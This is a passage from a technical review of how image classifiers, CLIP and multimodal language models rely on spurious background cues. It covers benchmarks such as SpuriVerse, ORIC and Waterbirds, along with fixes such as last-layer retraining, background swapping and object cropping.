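Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious cues are mainly a problem of the training set rather than the classifier. The gains from ImageNet-21k suggest that data plays a large role, but the three ordinary models trained only on ImageNet range from 0.803 to 0.882. That difference of 0.079 is about as large as the gains ConvNeXt-L (0.107) and ViT-B (0.067) got from better data, so architecture or training method matters too.

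### Removing a cue from the score

Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, SpuFix, needs no retraining or new labels. A class score is a sum of contributions, one from each pattern, plus a constant. SpuFix removes the positive contributions from the patterns that people marked as spurious:

corrected score = score − Σ max(contribution of spurious pattern, 0)

If the feeder pattern adds 3 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix subtracts 3. If it lowers the score, SpuFix leaves it alone.

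To apply this correction to another network, the method uses the same class's training images to find the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the original pattern, then removes the positive contributions along that direction. If the second network represents feeders very differently, the match will be poor and the correction will do little.

The correction raised the adversarially trained ResNet-50's AUC by 0.133 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. Other models gained much less, from 0.025 for VOLO-D5 to 0.002 for the CLIP-pretrained ViT-L/14, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. These models may have gained less because they relied less on the background cues, or because the matching missed some of their reliance.

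### CLIP's own cues and the effect of size

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched for misleading cues inside CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's image vector as a sum of a few active components from a list of 30,000. Many of these components respond to a recognisable thing, such as a watermark or a car logo. They estimated how much a component contributes to the match score between an image and a class name by multiplying the component's activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation.

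They then looked at images that scored highly for the wrong class. If a component's contribution was more than three standard deviations above its mean for real members of the class, they flagged it and checked it by hand. The flagged cases included ambiguous words such as "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text written in the image, and 57 spurious correlations. The test set for spurious correlations also included 50 cues from Spurious ImageNet.

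Dreyer and colleagues measured how well each model separated real members of a class from these distractors and from ImageNet images of other classes. Larger CLIP models did better on both, which seems to contradict the results from UrbanCars and the noise tests, where size had a weak effect.

The measure is part of the explanation. Suppose a feeder always adds 1 to a model's hummingbird score, photographs of real hummingbirds score m on average, and every score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then Φ((m − 1)/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

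| Average score of real hummingbirds (m) | Score added by the feeder | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 |

The larger CLIP models separate ordinary classes better, which suggests that their improvement came at least partly from recognising hummingbirds better, with the feeder's influence unchanged.

A constant preference for a class also doesn't affect an AUC. If a model scores every image slightly too high for "hummingbird", the images stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change, whereas a constant preference for country cars lowers worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. UrbanCars images also show the object and the misleading cue together, while Dreyer and colleagues' AUC mostly measures how well a model distinguishes the two when they appear in separate images.

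The size comparison is not matched either. Dreyer and colleagues found the failure cases in ViT-B/16, which probably put that model at a disadvantage. The larger ViT-L/14 was trained on the same DataComp data, but the largest model, ViT-H/14, was trained on DFN-5B, a different filtered dataset. The two smallest models differ mainly in patch size, not parameter count.

### When a cue comes from another network

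A list of cues from one network tests other models only on that network's mistakes. Salient ImageNet's labels come from a single ResNet-50, so a transformer that ignores those cues but uses others would look robust. The core masks have a similar problem because they mark the parts of the object that the ResNet responds to. Adding noise to those parts may have little effect on a transformer that recognises the object by other parts. Singla and colleagues enlarged the masks to cover more of the object, which reduces the problem but also counts some nearby background as core.

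Some cues clearly transfer between models. Neuhaus and colleagues found photographs of feeders, graffiti and plants that fooled three ordinary classifiers as well as the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Salient ImageNet's method had missed these three cues, although they also misled the ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi used. The five features that Singla and Feizi examined for hummingbirds showed similar groups of images, and none isolated the feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the class's training photographs. Which cues are missed therefore depends on the search method as well as the network.

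Spurious ImageNet may overstate how widely its cues transfer, because it includes only photographs that at least two of the four classifiers misclassified. One of the four was a ConvNeXt-B, which could help explain why the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet scored below the less accurate ViT-B. But models not used in the selection, such as VOLO-D5, also scored well below perfect.

A ResNet's list of cues can leave out CLIP's text-related failures, because an ImageNet classifier has no text encoder to confuse the two meanings of "crane". Dreyer and colleagues' benchmark combines cues from a CLIP model and an ImageNet network, but they tested it only on CLIP models and on linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features.

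## Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. Most of these models process the image with an encoder, often CLIP or the similar SigLIP, so any background reliance in the encoder can carry over. They also have a source of expectations that an ordinary classifier lacks, a language model that has learned from text alone that cows live in fields and that fruit is not usually found on operating tables.

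### Two stages at which a scene can mislead

*Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) describes how LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, processes a picture. The encoder turns the picture into 576 patch vectors, and a small network converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer from the converted vectors, called image tokens, and the question.

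A scene can first mislead a multimodal language model at the encoder. In tests by Bersch and colleagues, CLIP's encoder was among the models that lost accuracy on unrelated backgrounds. When the models saw scenes without the object, about a quarter of their wrong guesses were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's class, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance. A scene can therefore point an encoder towards a family of objects even when none of them is present.

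The second stage is the language model. Vilas and colleagues gave the language models on which LLaVA and InternVL3.5 are built the name of an object, without a picture, and asked which of eight scenes it came from. LLaVA's language model named a scene that suits the object 79% of the time, and InternVL3.5's did so 94% of the time. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), when an object is partly hidden or the resolution is low, the language model may use such knowledge to fill in a plausible object that is not there.

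The background can therefore affect the answer twice, once through the encoder and once through the language model. Suppose that in the encoder a cow's appearance favours "cow" over "seal" by 100 to 1, and the beach behind it favours "seal" by 50 to 1. The combined odds are still 2 to 1 for "cow". If the language model then divides these odds by 5 because cows are rare on beaches, they become 2.5 to 1 for "seal".

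Visual evidence can also override a model's expectations. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that answers contradicting common sense came from particular image patches, such as those showing oranges on an operating table.

### SpuriVerse and its real errors

Researchers cannot easily list the misleading cues that a model learned from billions of web pages and pictures, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's mistakes.

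1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing test sets and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and people confirmed 194 of them.
3. For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in both sets.
4. They kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 points more accurate without the cue.

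This left 124 cues, each with one original picture and ten generated ones, for 1,364 questions in all. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models in 2025. The best scored 37.9% on the original pictures, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

Scores below chance are less surprising given that every question includes a wrong option GPT-4o had already chosen. GPT-4o itself scored 15.3% rather than zero only because its answers vary between runs. The generated pictures are a slightly fairer test, and OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on them, 51.5%.

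SpuriVerse is also only partly a test of backgrounds. Its category for them, "contextual cues", includes a case where a model describes a person as wet because a lake is nearby. Two other categories, objects that usually appear together and distractingly prominent objects, make up 70% of the cues. All the models for which Yang and colleagues report results by category scored below 50% on contextual cues, but there are too few of these cues to rank the models.

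Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on some of the cues and tested them on others. The table shows accuracy on original pictures with unseen cues and on ordinary questions, averaged over five random splits.

| Training questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen cues | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
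| Original pictures with cues | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. But the models may have learned only to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong in every training question with a cue. That habit could improve accuracy on unseen cues, but it would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions did fall by 14 and 17 points after training on the generated pictures.

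A warning in the prompt reduced accuracy on ordinary questions less. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o that the picture might contain misleading features and asked it to describe them first, that accuracy fell by only 2 points, while accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%.

### From an object to its scene, and back

Vilas and colleagues tested how well multimodal models can identify a scene from a single object. They took 2,392 objects in photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens, forests and coasts, and turned everything except the object grey. LLaVA-1.5 named the right scene for 58.6% of the objects and InternVL3.5 for 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When any scene in which the object sometimes appears was counted as correct, both models scored about 85%.

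LLaVA chose the right scene 41.8% of the time even when it misidentified the object, and InternVL did so 31.0% of the time. The scene's name was also partly readable from the object's image tokens in the first layer of the language model, so some of the association between object and scene probably comes from the encoder.

These results show that the models have learned which objects and scenes go together, but a scene can predict an object much less strongly than the object predicts the scene. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of cows, 90 of them in pastures, and 900 photographs of pastures in total. A photograph of a cow then has a 90% chance of showing a pasture, but a photograph of a pasture has only a 10% chance of showing a cow. A model that has learned both probabilities would confidently infer a pasture from a cow, but an empty pasture would do little to help or harm its ability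 to name an animal.

Vilas and colleagues compared object naming with and without the background. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 62% with the full scene to 71% with the object alone, while InternVL's fell from 91% to 76%. The study's design makes both changes hard to interpret. The models chose from eight objects, each typical of a different scene, so recognising a kitchen could be enough to pick the stove. The prompt for the full photograph also did not specify which object to name, which may have lowered LLaVA's accuracy in cluttered rooms.

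*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, by Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), provides stronger evidence that models infer an object's identity from its scene. The researchers used an image generator to replace objects in COCO photographs with others that suited the scene well, moderately or poorly. They then gave six open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the object's coordinates and asked them to name it.

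Accuracy was about 80% for the original objects and for new examples of the same kind, about 50% for different objects that suited the scene well, and about 40% for those that suited it moderately or poorly. Most of the drop therefore occurred between objects that all suited the scene, perhaps because the replacements were less common or the generator drew them badly. Only about 10 points seem to be due to how well the object suited the scene.

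Merlo and colleagues also added noise to one part of the picture at a time. When the object suited the scene poorly, accuracy rose steadily as they hid more of the scene, so the scene had been distracting the models. Moderate noise on the object instead reduced accuracy to about 50% for objects of the original kind and nearly to zero for all the replacements. With the object obscured, the models apparently named what the scene suggested, which was right only when the usual object was there.

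To check that the generator was not responsible, they tested the smallest model on VISIONS, a set of real photographs of rooms containing suitable or unsuitable objects, and found similar patterns. In both sets, its language model gave more attention to objects that did not fit, even when it named them wrongly. As in the vision transformers that Bersch and colleagues studied, evidence of the object can reach the model without determining its answer.

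### Unexpected objects and expected ones that are missing

A scene can make a model miss an object that is present or report one that is absent. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested for both errors with 2,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. To find unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a photograph and asked whether a smaller one would be there. They kept the objects for which GPT-5 wrongly answered no. To find absent but plausible objects, they used CLIP to pick those whose names best matched a similar photograph. For example, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

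GPT-5's accuracy fell more on plausible absent objects than on unexpected present ones. It found 81.5% of randomly chosen objects that were present and 71.9% of the unexpected ones, a log-odds drop of 0.54. It correctly reported 96.1% of randomly chosen absent objects as absent but only 84.5% of the plausible ones, a drop of 1.52.

The language model is not necessarily the cause of the missed objects. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an object detector that matches image regions to words and does not write answers, found 95.5% of the random objects and 91.6% of the unexpected ones. The gap is only 3.9 percentage points, but the drop in log-odds, 0.67, is as large as GPT-5's. Unexpected objects may be harder to recognise, at least partly because of the encoder.

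Li and colleagues conclude that expectations from the scene as a whole cause models the most difficulty. For each of three models, they classified 50 errors that persisted through four wordings of the question and attributed 23 to 25 of them to such expectations. However, about half of a sample of 300 questions that people checked also involved these expectations, so such questions seem no harder than the others, which mostly concern objects that usually appear together.

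Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions, with a reward for correct answers, raised its accuracy from 79.6% to 82.9%. Most of the gain came from absent objects, which the model correctly reported as absent 89.8% of the time, up from 84.7%. The share of unexpected objects it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

### Model size and generation

The table compares older and newer models on the ORIC questions and on POPE, an earlier test with ordinary questions about COCO photographs. The last column is computed from the accuracies.

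| Model | Released | Ordinary questions | Incongruous questions | Log-odds drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4v-9B | 2024 | 84.1% | 64.9% | 1.05 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 2024 | 88.1% | 74.6% | 0.93 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 2025 | 86.9% | 71.4% | 0.97 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2025 | 87.7% | 72.3% | 1.01 |
| InternVL3-9B | 2025 | 88.7% | 77.0% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 88.6% | 78.8% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2025 | 88.0% | 79.6% | 0.63 |

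LLaVA-v1.6, InternVL3, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL are almost equal on ordinary questions, but the three newer models score 2 to 5 points higher than LLaVA-v1.6 on incongruous ones. Greater accuracy on ordinary questions cannot explain that improvement, though label errors may hide some differences on those questions if they keep every model below 90%. A large gap between ordinary and incongruous questions remains, and newer models do not always do better, as Kimi-VL's results show.

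Some of the gap comes from object size rather than the scene, because the incongruous questions are about smaller objects. Small objects make up 45% of the objects in ORIC and 28% of those in POPE. But GPT-5's recall also fell for large objects, from 94.3% to 84.3%.

Emu3, which feeds image tokens directly into the language model instead of using a separate encoder, still fell from 86.7% to 65.8%, a log-odds drop of 1.22.

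Larger models do not reliably do better either. On SpuriVerse's original pictures, Llama 3.2 scored 37.9% with 11 billion parameters and 31.5% with 90 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 33.9% with 7 billion and 37.9% with 32 billion. With 124 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 4 points, so both differences could be due to chance. On the generated pictures, the larger Llama again scored lower, by 4.5 points, and the two Qwen models were level.

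The newest test is ContraSense, from *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026). It has 4,698 questions about generated pictures that defy common sense. The best closed model answered about 60% correctly, and people answered 96% correctly. Only one of the five kinds of picture shows unlikely scenes, such as a boat in a bathroom. Others show things like black bananas or burning ice, so the 36-point difference does not measure background reliance. There seem to be no published results for a model released in 2026 that score fitting and unfitting scenes separately.

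## Linear probes and fine-tuning on pretrained models

Classifiers built on a pretrained network often add only a single new layer to it. Depending on that layer's weights, the same features can give a classifier that relies heavily on the background or one that almost ignores it.

### How the last layer weighs the background

In the Waterbirds training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on their usual background. Suppose one feature perfectly records whether the background is water, and the two classes are equally common. A last layer trained on these images should treat water as 19-to-1 evidence for a waterbird (0.95 ÷ 0.05), which adds ln 19, or 2.94, to the log-odds. If each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water, the feature's weight should be zero.

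For a landbird over water, the other features might favour "landbird" by 10 to 1. With the first last layer, the model predicts "waterbird" at odds of 19 to 10. With the second, it classifies the bird correctly, although the features are identical.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, then tested it on complete images, birds alone and backgrounds alone. The network's score for a class on a complete image was roughly the sum of its scores for that class on the bird alone and on the background alone.

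In zero-shot classification, the text vectors for the class names act as the last layer, so the wording of the prompts affects how much the classifier relies on the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of only 31.5% for zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds, while Rubinstein and colleagues got 83.6% from OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The two studies may have used different CLIP models, but prompts could also matter, since the word "waterbird" itself contains "water".

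### What training leaves in the features

Kirichenko and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on complete images and on birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, complete images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
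| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained with no birds on the wrong background recognised the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had learned the bird features, but the background outweighed them on complete images. The network in the last row could not have learned a link between bird and background from Waterbirds, yet it did little better on complete images than the one trained with the 95% correlation. Low worst-group accuracy therefore does not always mean that a network has learned such a link, because unfamiliar clutter can also lower it.

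Birds also misled the networks when the task was to name the background. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on complete images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. This suggests that the networks use whatever predicts the label and have no special preference for scenes.

### Retraining the last layer

If the features are good and the last-layer weights are bad, replacing those weights should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting. They train the network normally, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. On Waterbirds, the rarest combination has 133 held-out images, so each fit uses about 500 images to weigh 2,048 features. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the final layer averages ten fits on different random subsets.

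Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of group DRO, which trains the whole network to minimise the loss on its worst group. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected, because the new layer mostly stops using the background and the familiar combinations have 95% of the weight in the average.

Retraining the last layer also removed most of the effect of the fine-tuning settings. With a stronger penalty on large parameters, it raised worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%. Much of the instability of Waterbirds scores therefore seems to come from the last layer.

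### How much comes from pretraining

In an experiment, the same researchers separated the contributions of pretraining, training on Waterbirds and retraining the last layer. All figures are worst-group accuracies of a ResNet-50.

| Network | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waterbirds from scratch | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, not trained on Waterbirds | not applicable | 88.7% |
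| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |

Without pretraining, the network is barely better than chance after last-layer retraining, since 4,795 images are too few to learn what birds look like. With last-layer retraining, pretraining adds 39 points, and fine-tuning the features on Waterbirds adds only 4 more. Retraining the last layer adds 18 points to the pretrained and fine-tuned network, but this gain depends on features learned in pretraining.

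The results differ on CelebA, which has about 163,000 training portraits. A network trained from scratch reached 85.0% after retraining, while ImageNet features without training on CelebA reached 73.1%. Pretraining matters most when the task's own data are scarce and resemble the pretraining images.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, extended the comparison to 78 models on Waterbirds. Retraining the last layer raised their ResNet-50 from 68.9% to 91.1%, and a ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet from 88.9% to 97.2%. The ConvNeXt-L led by 20 points before retraining and by 6 after. Its score before retraining was close to the 89.3% that Ghosal and colleagues had reported for a vision transformer, and Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks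 and vision transformers.

Before retraining, many of the 78 models had worst-group accuracies near 20%, and worst-group accuracy had little relation to average accuracy. After retraining, the two were closely and almost linearly related. More accurate models generally encoded better information about the birds, but did not necessarily use it.

Group DRO's advantage over ordinary training was also mostly in the last layer. Retraining that layer did not improve Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, but it let the ordinarily trained model catch up.

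Izmailov and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the background type from the same features. In one comparison, accuracy was about 91% even for the worst group. Training a new last layer makes the classifier rely less on the background, but the features still contain information about it.

These results are weaker evidence about background reliance in general than their size suggests. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached 94.0% on Waterbirds when its features were not trained on that dataset, and 94.3% when they were. Izmailov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21k already has classes for many of the bird species, and they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of what a network learns.

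### Where retraining falls short

Refitting the last layer requires counterexamples, meaning images whose background does not match their label. Learning the features seems to require them much less. When Kirichenko and colleagues left every counterexample out of feature training but used some to fit the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%. Without counterexamples, refitting the last layer just relearns the correlation between background and label. When Roder and Schweighofer tested the method this way, it scored 15.1%, below the 33.4% of an ordinarily trained network.

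The gains are also smaller on ImageNet-9. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted one last layer on ordinary photographs and another on objects pasted onto random-class backgrounds. When the background changed, the prediction stayed the same for 87.5% of the test images with the first layer and 92.4% with the second. On objects with random backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background's class fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. Some of these matches are ordinary mistakes, but if the features mix object and scene, no choice of last-layer weights can fully separate the two.

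In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) similarly found that last-layer retraining could raise worst-group accuracy on medical images, but that the model remained susceptible to spurious cues.

### What fine-tuning does to robustness

Fine-tuning changes the features as well as the last layer, so it can lose some of what pretraining provided. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked effective robustness, a model's accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Models pretrained on larger datasets showed it partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the time training converged. Effective robustness increased with the size, diversity and difficulty of the data.

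A model can lose effective robustness while still improving on the shifted test set, but fine-tuning can also lower its accuracy there. According to *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), a fully fine-tuned model can do worse than a linear probe when the shift is large, though it does better on ordinary test images. The new last layer usually starts with random weights, and the first training steps adapt the features to it, changing them more for images like the training ones than for other images.

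If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, fine-tuning will shift the features for cows on grass to suit the new last layer, while the features for cows on beaches barely change. The last layer then no longer fits the beach photographs. The proposed remedy, training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning from it, gave better accuracy on both kinds of test image.

The evidence is mixed on whether linear probes are safer than fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting a pretrained model and found that accuracy under shift was lowest for linear probes, at 61%, and highest for full fine-tuning, at 73%. However, the shifts it tested were between kinds of picture, such as photographs, infographics and quick sketches. A probe fitted to photographs may lack the right features for sketches, so this result does not show how probes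 handle a change of background, such as a cow on a beach instead of in a pasture.

ImageNet-E allows a more direct comparison because it edits the backgrounds of images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP's ViT-B/16 made far fewer errors on random backgrounds than it had as a zero-shot classifier, but its drop in log-odds grew from 0.98 to 1.57. The drop for a ViT-B/16 trained with labels from the start was 1.34. Some of the growth may be an artefact of averaging, because many of the zero-shot model's errors probably have nothing to do with the background and dilute its effect. The increase is still consistent with the argument that a pretrained model learns to use background correlations when it is fine-tuned on a labelled dataset where they are strong.

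Results on Waterbirds give some evidence that this damage is not permanent. Izmailov and colleagues found that longer training could lower worst-group accuracy without lowering the accuracy that could be reached by retraining the last layer. That accuracy levelled off within five passes through the data. On this dataset, at least, fine-tuning mostly harmed the last layer's weights rather than the features.

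### Swapping backgrounds during training

When no counterexamples exist, one can make them. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, builds them from the training images:

1. People mark which patches of a few hundred images show the object. For Waterbirds they marked 287 images, about 5% of the training set.
2. A small network learns from these marks to find the object in every training image.
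3. An image generator fills the hole that the object leaves in each background.
4. During training, the program resizes, shifts and rotates an object at random and pastes it onto a filled background from another image. It first picks a class at random and then a background from that class, so the background no longer predicts the label.

AutoBackSwap adds no computation at test time because only the classifier runs. With no counterexamples in the training data, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. The next best method, which uses exact outlines of every training object, reached 79.1%. When the usual counterexamples were available, AutoBackSwap led the next best method, last-layer retraining, by only about 2 points.

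Filling the hole with the image's average colour or with scrambled pixels lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Masks that included some background did almost no harm, but masks that missed parts of the bird lowered accuracy sharply, probably because pieces of one bird then stayed in the background behind another.

Standard heavy augmentation, which blends images and pastes patches of one onto another, lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% when there were no counterexamples. Izmailov and colleagues saw a smaller drop with random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle of the image and is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole scene.

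The tests favour AutoBackSwap in two ways. Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto scenes, so AutoBackSwap's artificial images resemble the test images. The test set also has equal numbers of matching and mismatched backgrounds, which hides any loss of accuracy on photographs where the scene would have helped. Xiao and colleagues found such a loss after training only on pasted objects.

The benefit was smaller on Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the hardest version, the worst group scored 64.3% with AutoBackSwap and 51.3% with ordinary training, while zero-shot CLIP reached 79.9%. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that CLIP did well because web data contain so many pictures of dogs.

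### Classifying the object and the whole image separately

Background swapping teaches a classifier to ignore the scene even when the scene would help. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, keep both sources of evidence and choose between them for each photograph. A detector that needs no class names draws boxes around likely objects and gives each box a score, w, for how much it looks like an object. The classifier then labels each cropped box and also the whole image, with a confidence, p, for each label. The crop with the highest w × p competes with the whole image:

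use the crop's label if w × p(crop) > w₁ × p(whole image)

Here w₁ is the highest box score in the photograph. If the winning crop comes from that box, the scores cancel and the rule chooses the label with the higher confidence. It would choose "cow" at 90% for the crop over "seal" at 70% for the whole beach scene, but would keep "seal" if the animal were blurred and the crop's label had only 40% confidence.

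The method requires no retraining, so only the input changes, not the features or the last layer. The results below are for a small ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and for zero-shot SigLIP 2. The drop between the easy and hard halves of CounterAnimal is computed in log-odds.

| Model | Input | ImageNet | Easy half | Hard half | Log-odds drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | whole image | 82.4% | 87.3% | 71.6% | 1.00 |
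| ConvNeXt | centre of the image | 82.9% | 89.7% | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| ConvNeXt | object crop | 82.2% | 89.2% | 77.6% | 0.86 |
| ConvNeXt | crop and whole image | 83.4% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 0.95 |
| SigLIP 2 | whole image | 82.1% | 92.0% | 82.4% | 0.89 |
| SigLIP 2 | object crop | 77.2% | 91.0% | 83.0% | 0.72 |
| SigLIP 2 | crop and whole image | 82.4% | 92.6% | 84.3% | 0.84 |

The combination scores highest in every accuracy column, but the drop in log-odds hardly changes. Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the general benefit of combining two predictions. For the ConvNeXt, cropping to the centre of the image gives most of the improvement without a detector. On ObjectNet, the centre crop raised its accuracy from 25.7% to 37.5%, and the full method raised it to 37.9%. A closer view of the object therefore probably explains more of these gains than removing the scene does.

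Separating the object from the background helped much more when the background was misleading. On Spawrious, a ResNet-50 scored 80.9% on whole images and 96.4% when the researchers trained and tested it on crops. Adding the whole image back lowered this to 91.9%. The rule for combining the two relies on confidence, and a network that has learned a strong shortcut can be confident in a wrong answer.

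The surroundings help identify fungi because many species grow only in certain habitats. Cropping the images lowered a ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%, while combining the crops with the full images raised it to 48.2%.

On Hard ImageNet, whose classes are strongly linked to their backgrounds, SigLIP 2 scored 74.4% on whole images, 57.3% on crops and 73.1% with the combined method. The combined method beat whole images when the detector had the true class name, so the main problem was getting the detector to find the right object.

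## Less context use or wider training coverage

Larger and newer pretrained models misclassify fewer objects on mismatched backgrounds, and there are three possible reasons. A model may give the background less weight. It may get more evidence from the object, so the same weight on the background changes fewer answers. Or its training images may have included the mismatched pair, such as a cow on a beach.

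### A sum of object and background evidence

The product of odds in the example of the cow and the seal becomes a sum after taking logarithms. For a choice between two classes,

log-odds of the right class = object evidence + background evidence

and the classifier is right when the sum is positive. Suppose a matching background adds w and a mismatched one subtracts w, while the object evidence varies from image to image around an average of m. If it follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, a bell curve close to the normal one, then

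log-odds of accuracy on matching backgrounds = m + w

log-odds of accuracy on mismatched backgrounds = m − w

The log-odds gap is 2w, whatever the value of m. A model that has learned a particular pair gets an extra term, c, for that pair only.

The table starts from a model with m = 1 and w = 0.5 and changes one thing at a time. In the last row, the training data included half of the test's mismatched pairs, and c = 1 for that half.

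| Model | Matching | Mismatched | Gap | Log-odds gap | Mismatched pairs absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 81.8% | 62.2% | 19.5 points | 1.00 | 62.2% |
| Less background weight (w = 0.25) | 77.7% | 67.9% | 9.8 points | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| Stronger object evidence (m = 2) | 92.4% | 81.8% | 10.7 points | 1.00 | 81.8% |
| Learned pairs (c = 1 for half) | 81.8% | 72.0% | 9.8 points | 0.56 | 62.2% |

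All three changes roughly halve the background gap. Stronger object evidence leaves the background weight unchanged, so the gap would shrink to 1.8 points at m = 4 but return to 19.5 points for any object small or blurred enough to bring m back down to 1. Learning half of the pairs produces the same gap as halving the background weight, but the model does no better on pairs it wasn't trained on.

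The explanations make different predictions for three kinds of test.

| Explanation | Background-only accuracy | Pairs absent from training | Two models that differ in one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less background weight | falls | improve like other pairs | log-odds gap shrinks |
| Stronger object evidence | stays the same | improve like other pairs | log-odds gap stays the same |
| Learned pairs | changes little | do not improve | gap shrinks if the data change, for the added pairs only |

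The prediction for background-only accuracy is the weakest, because a network could ignore the scene when an object is present and still use it when there is none. The first and third explanations also overlap. If cows appear in enough different places, the scene predicts the label less well, so ordinary training will lower w for every pair. In that case, wide training coverage causes the lower background weight, and it is a rival explanation only if the benefit is limited to pairs in the training data.

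### Scene embeddings that split into two parts

The sum is only a model, but image-text models come close to working this way. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted random objects from COCO onto random photographs of places to make 300,000 scenes. They encoded each scene, its object and its background separately as vectors of length 1 and compared them:

additivity = cosine of the angle between the scene's vector and (object vector + background vector)

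A score of 1 means that the scene's vector points exactly along the sum of the other two.

| Image encoder | Base size | Large size |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CLIP | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Supervised, ImageNet | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

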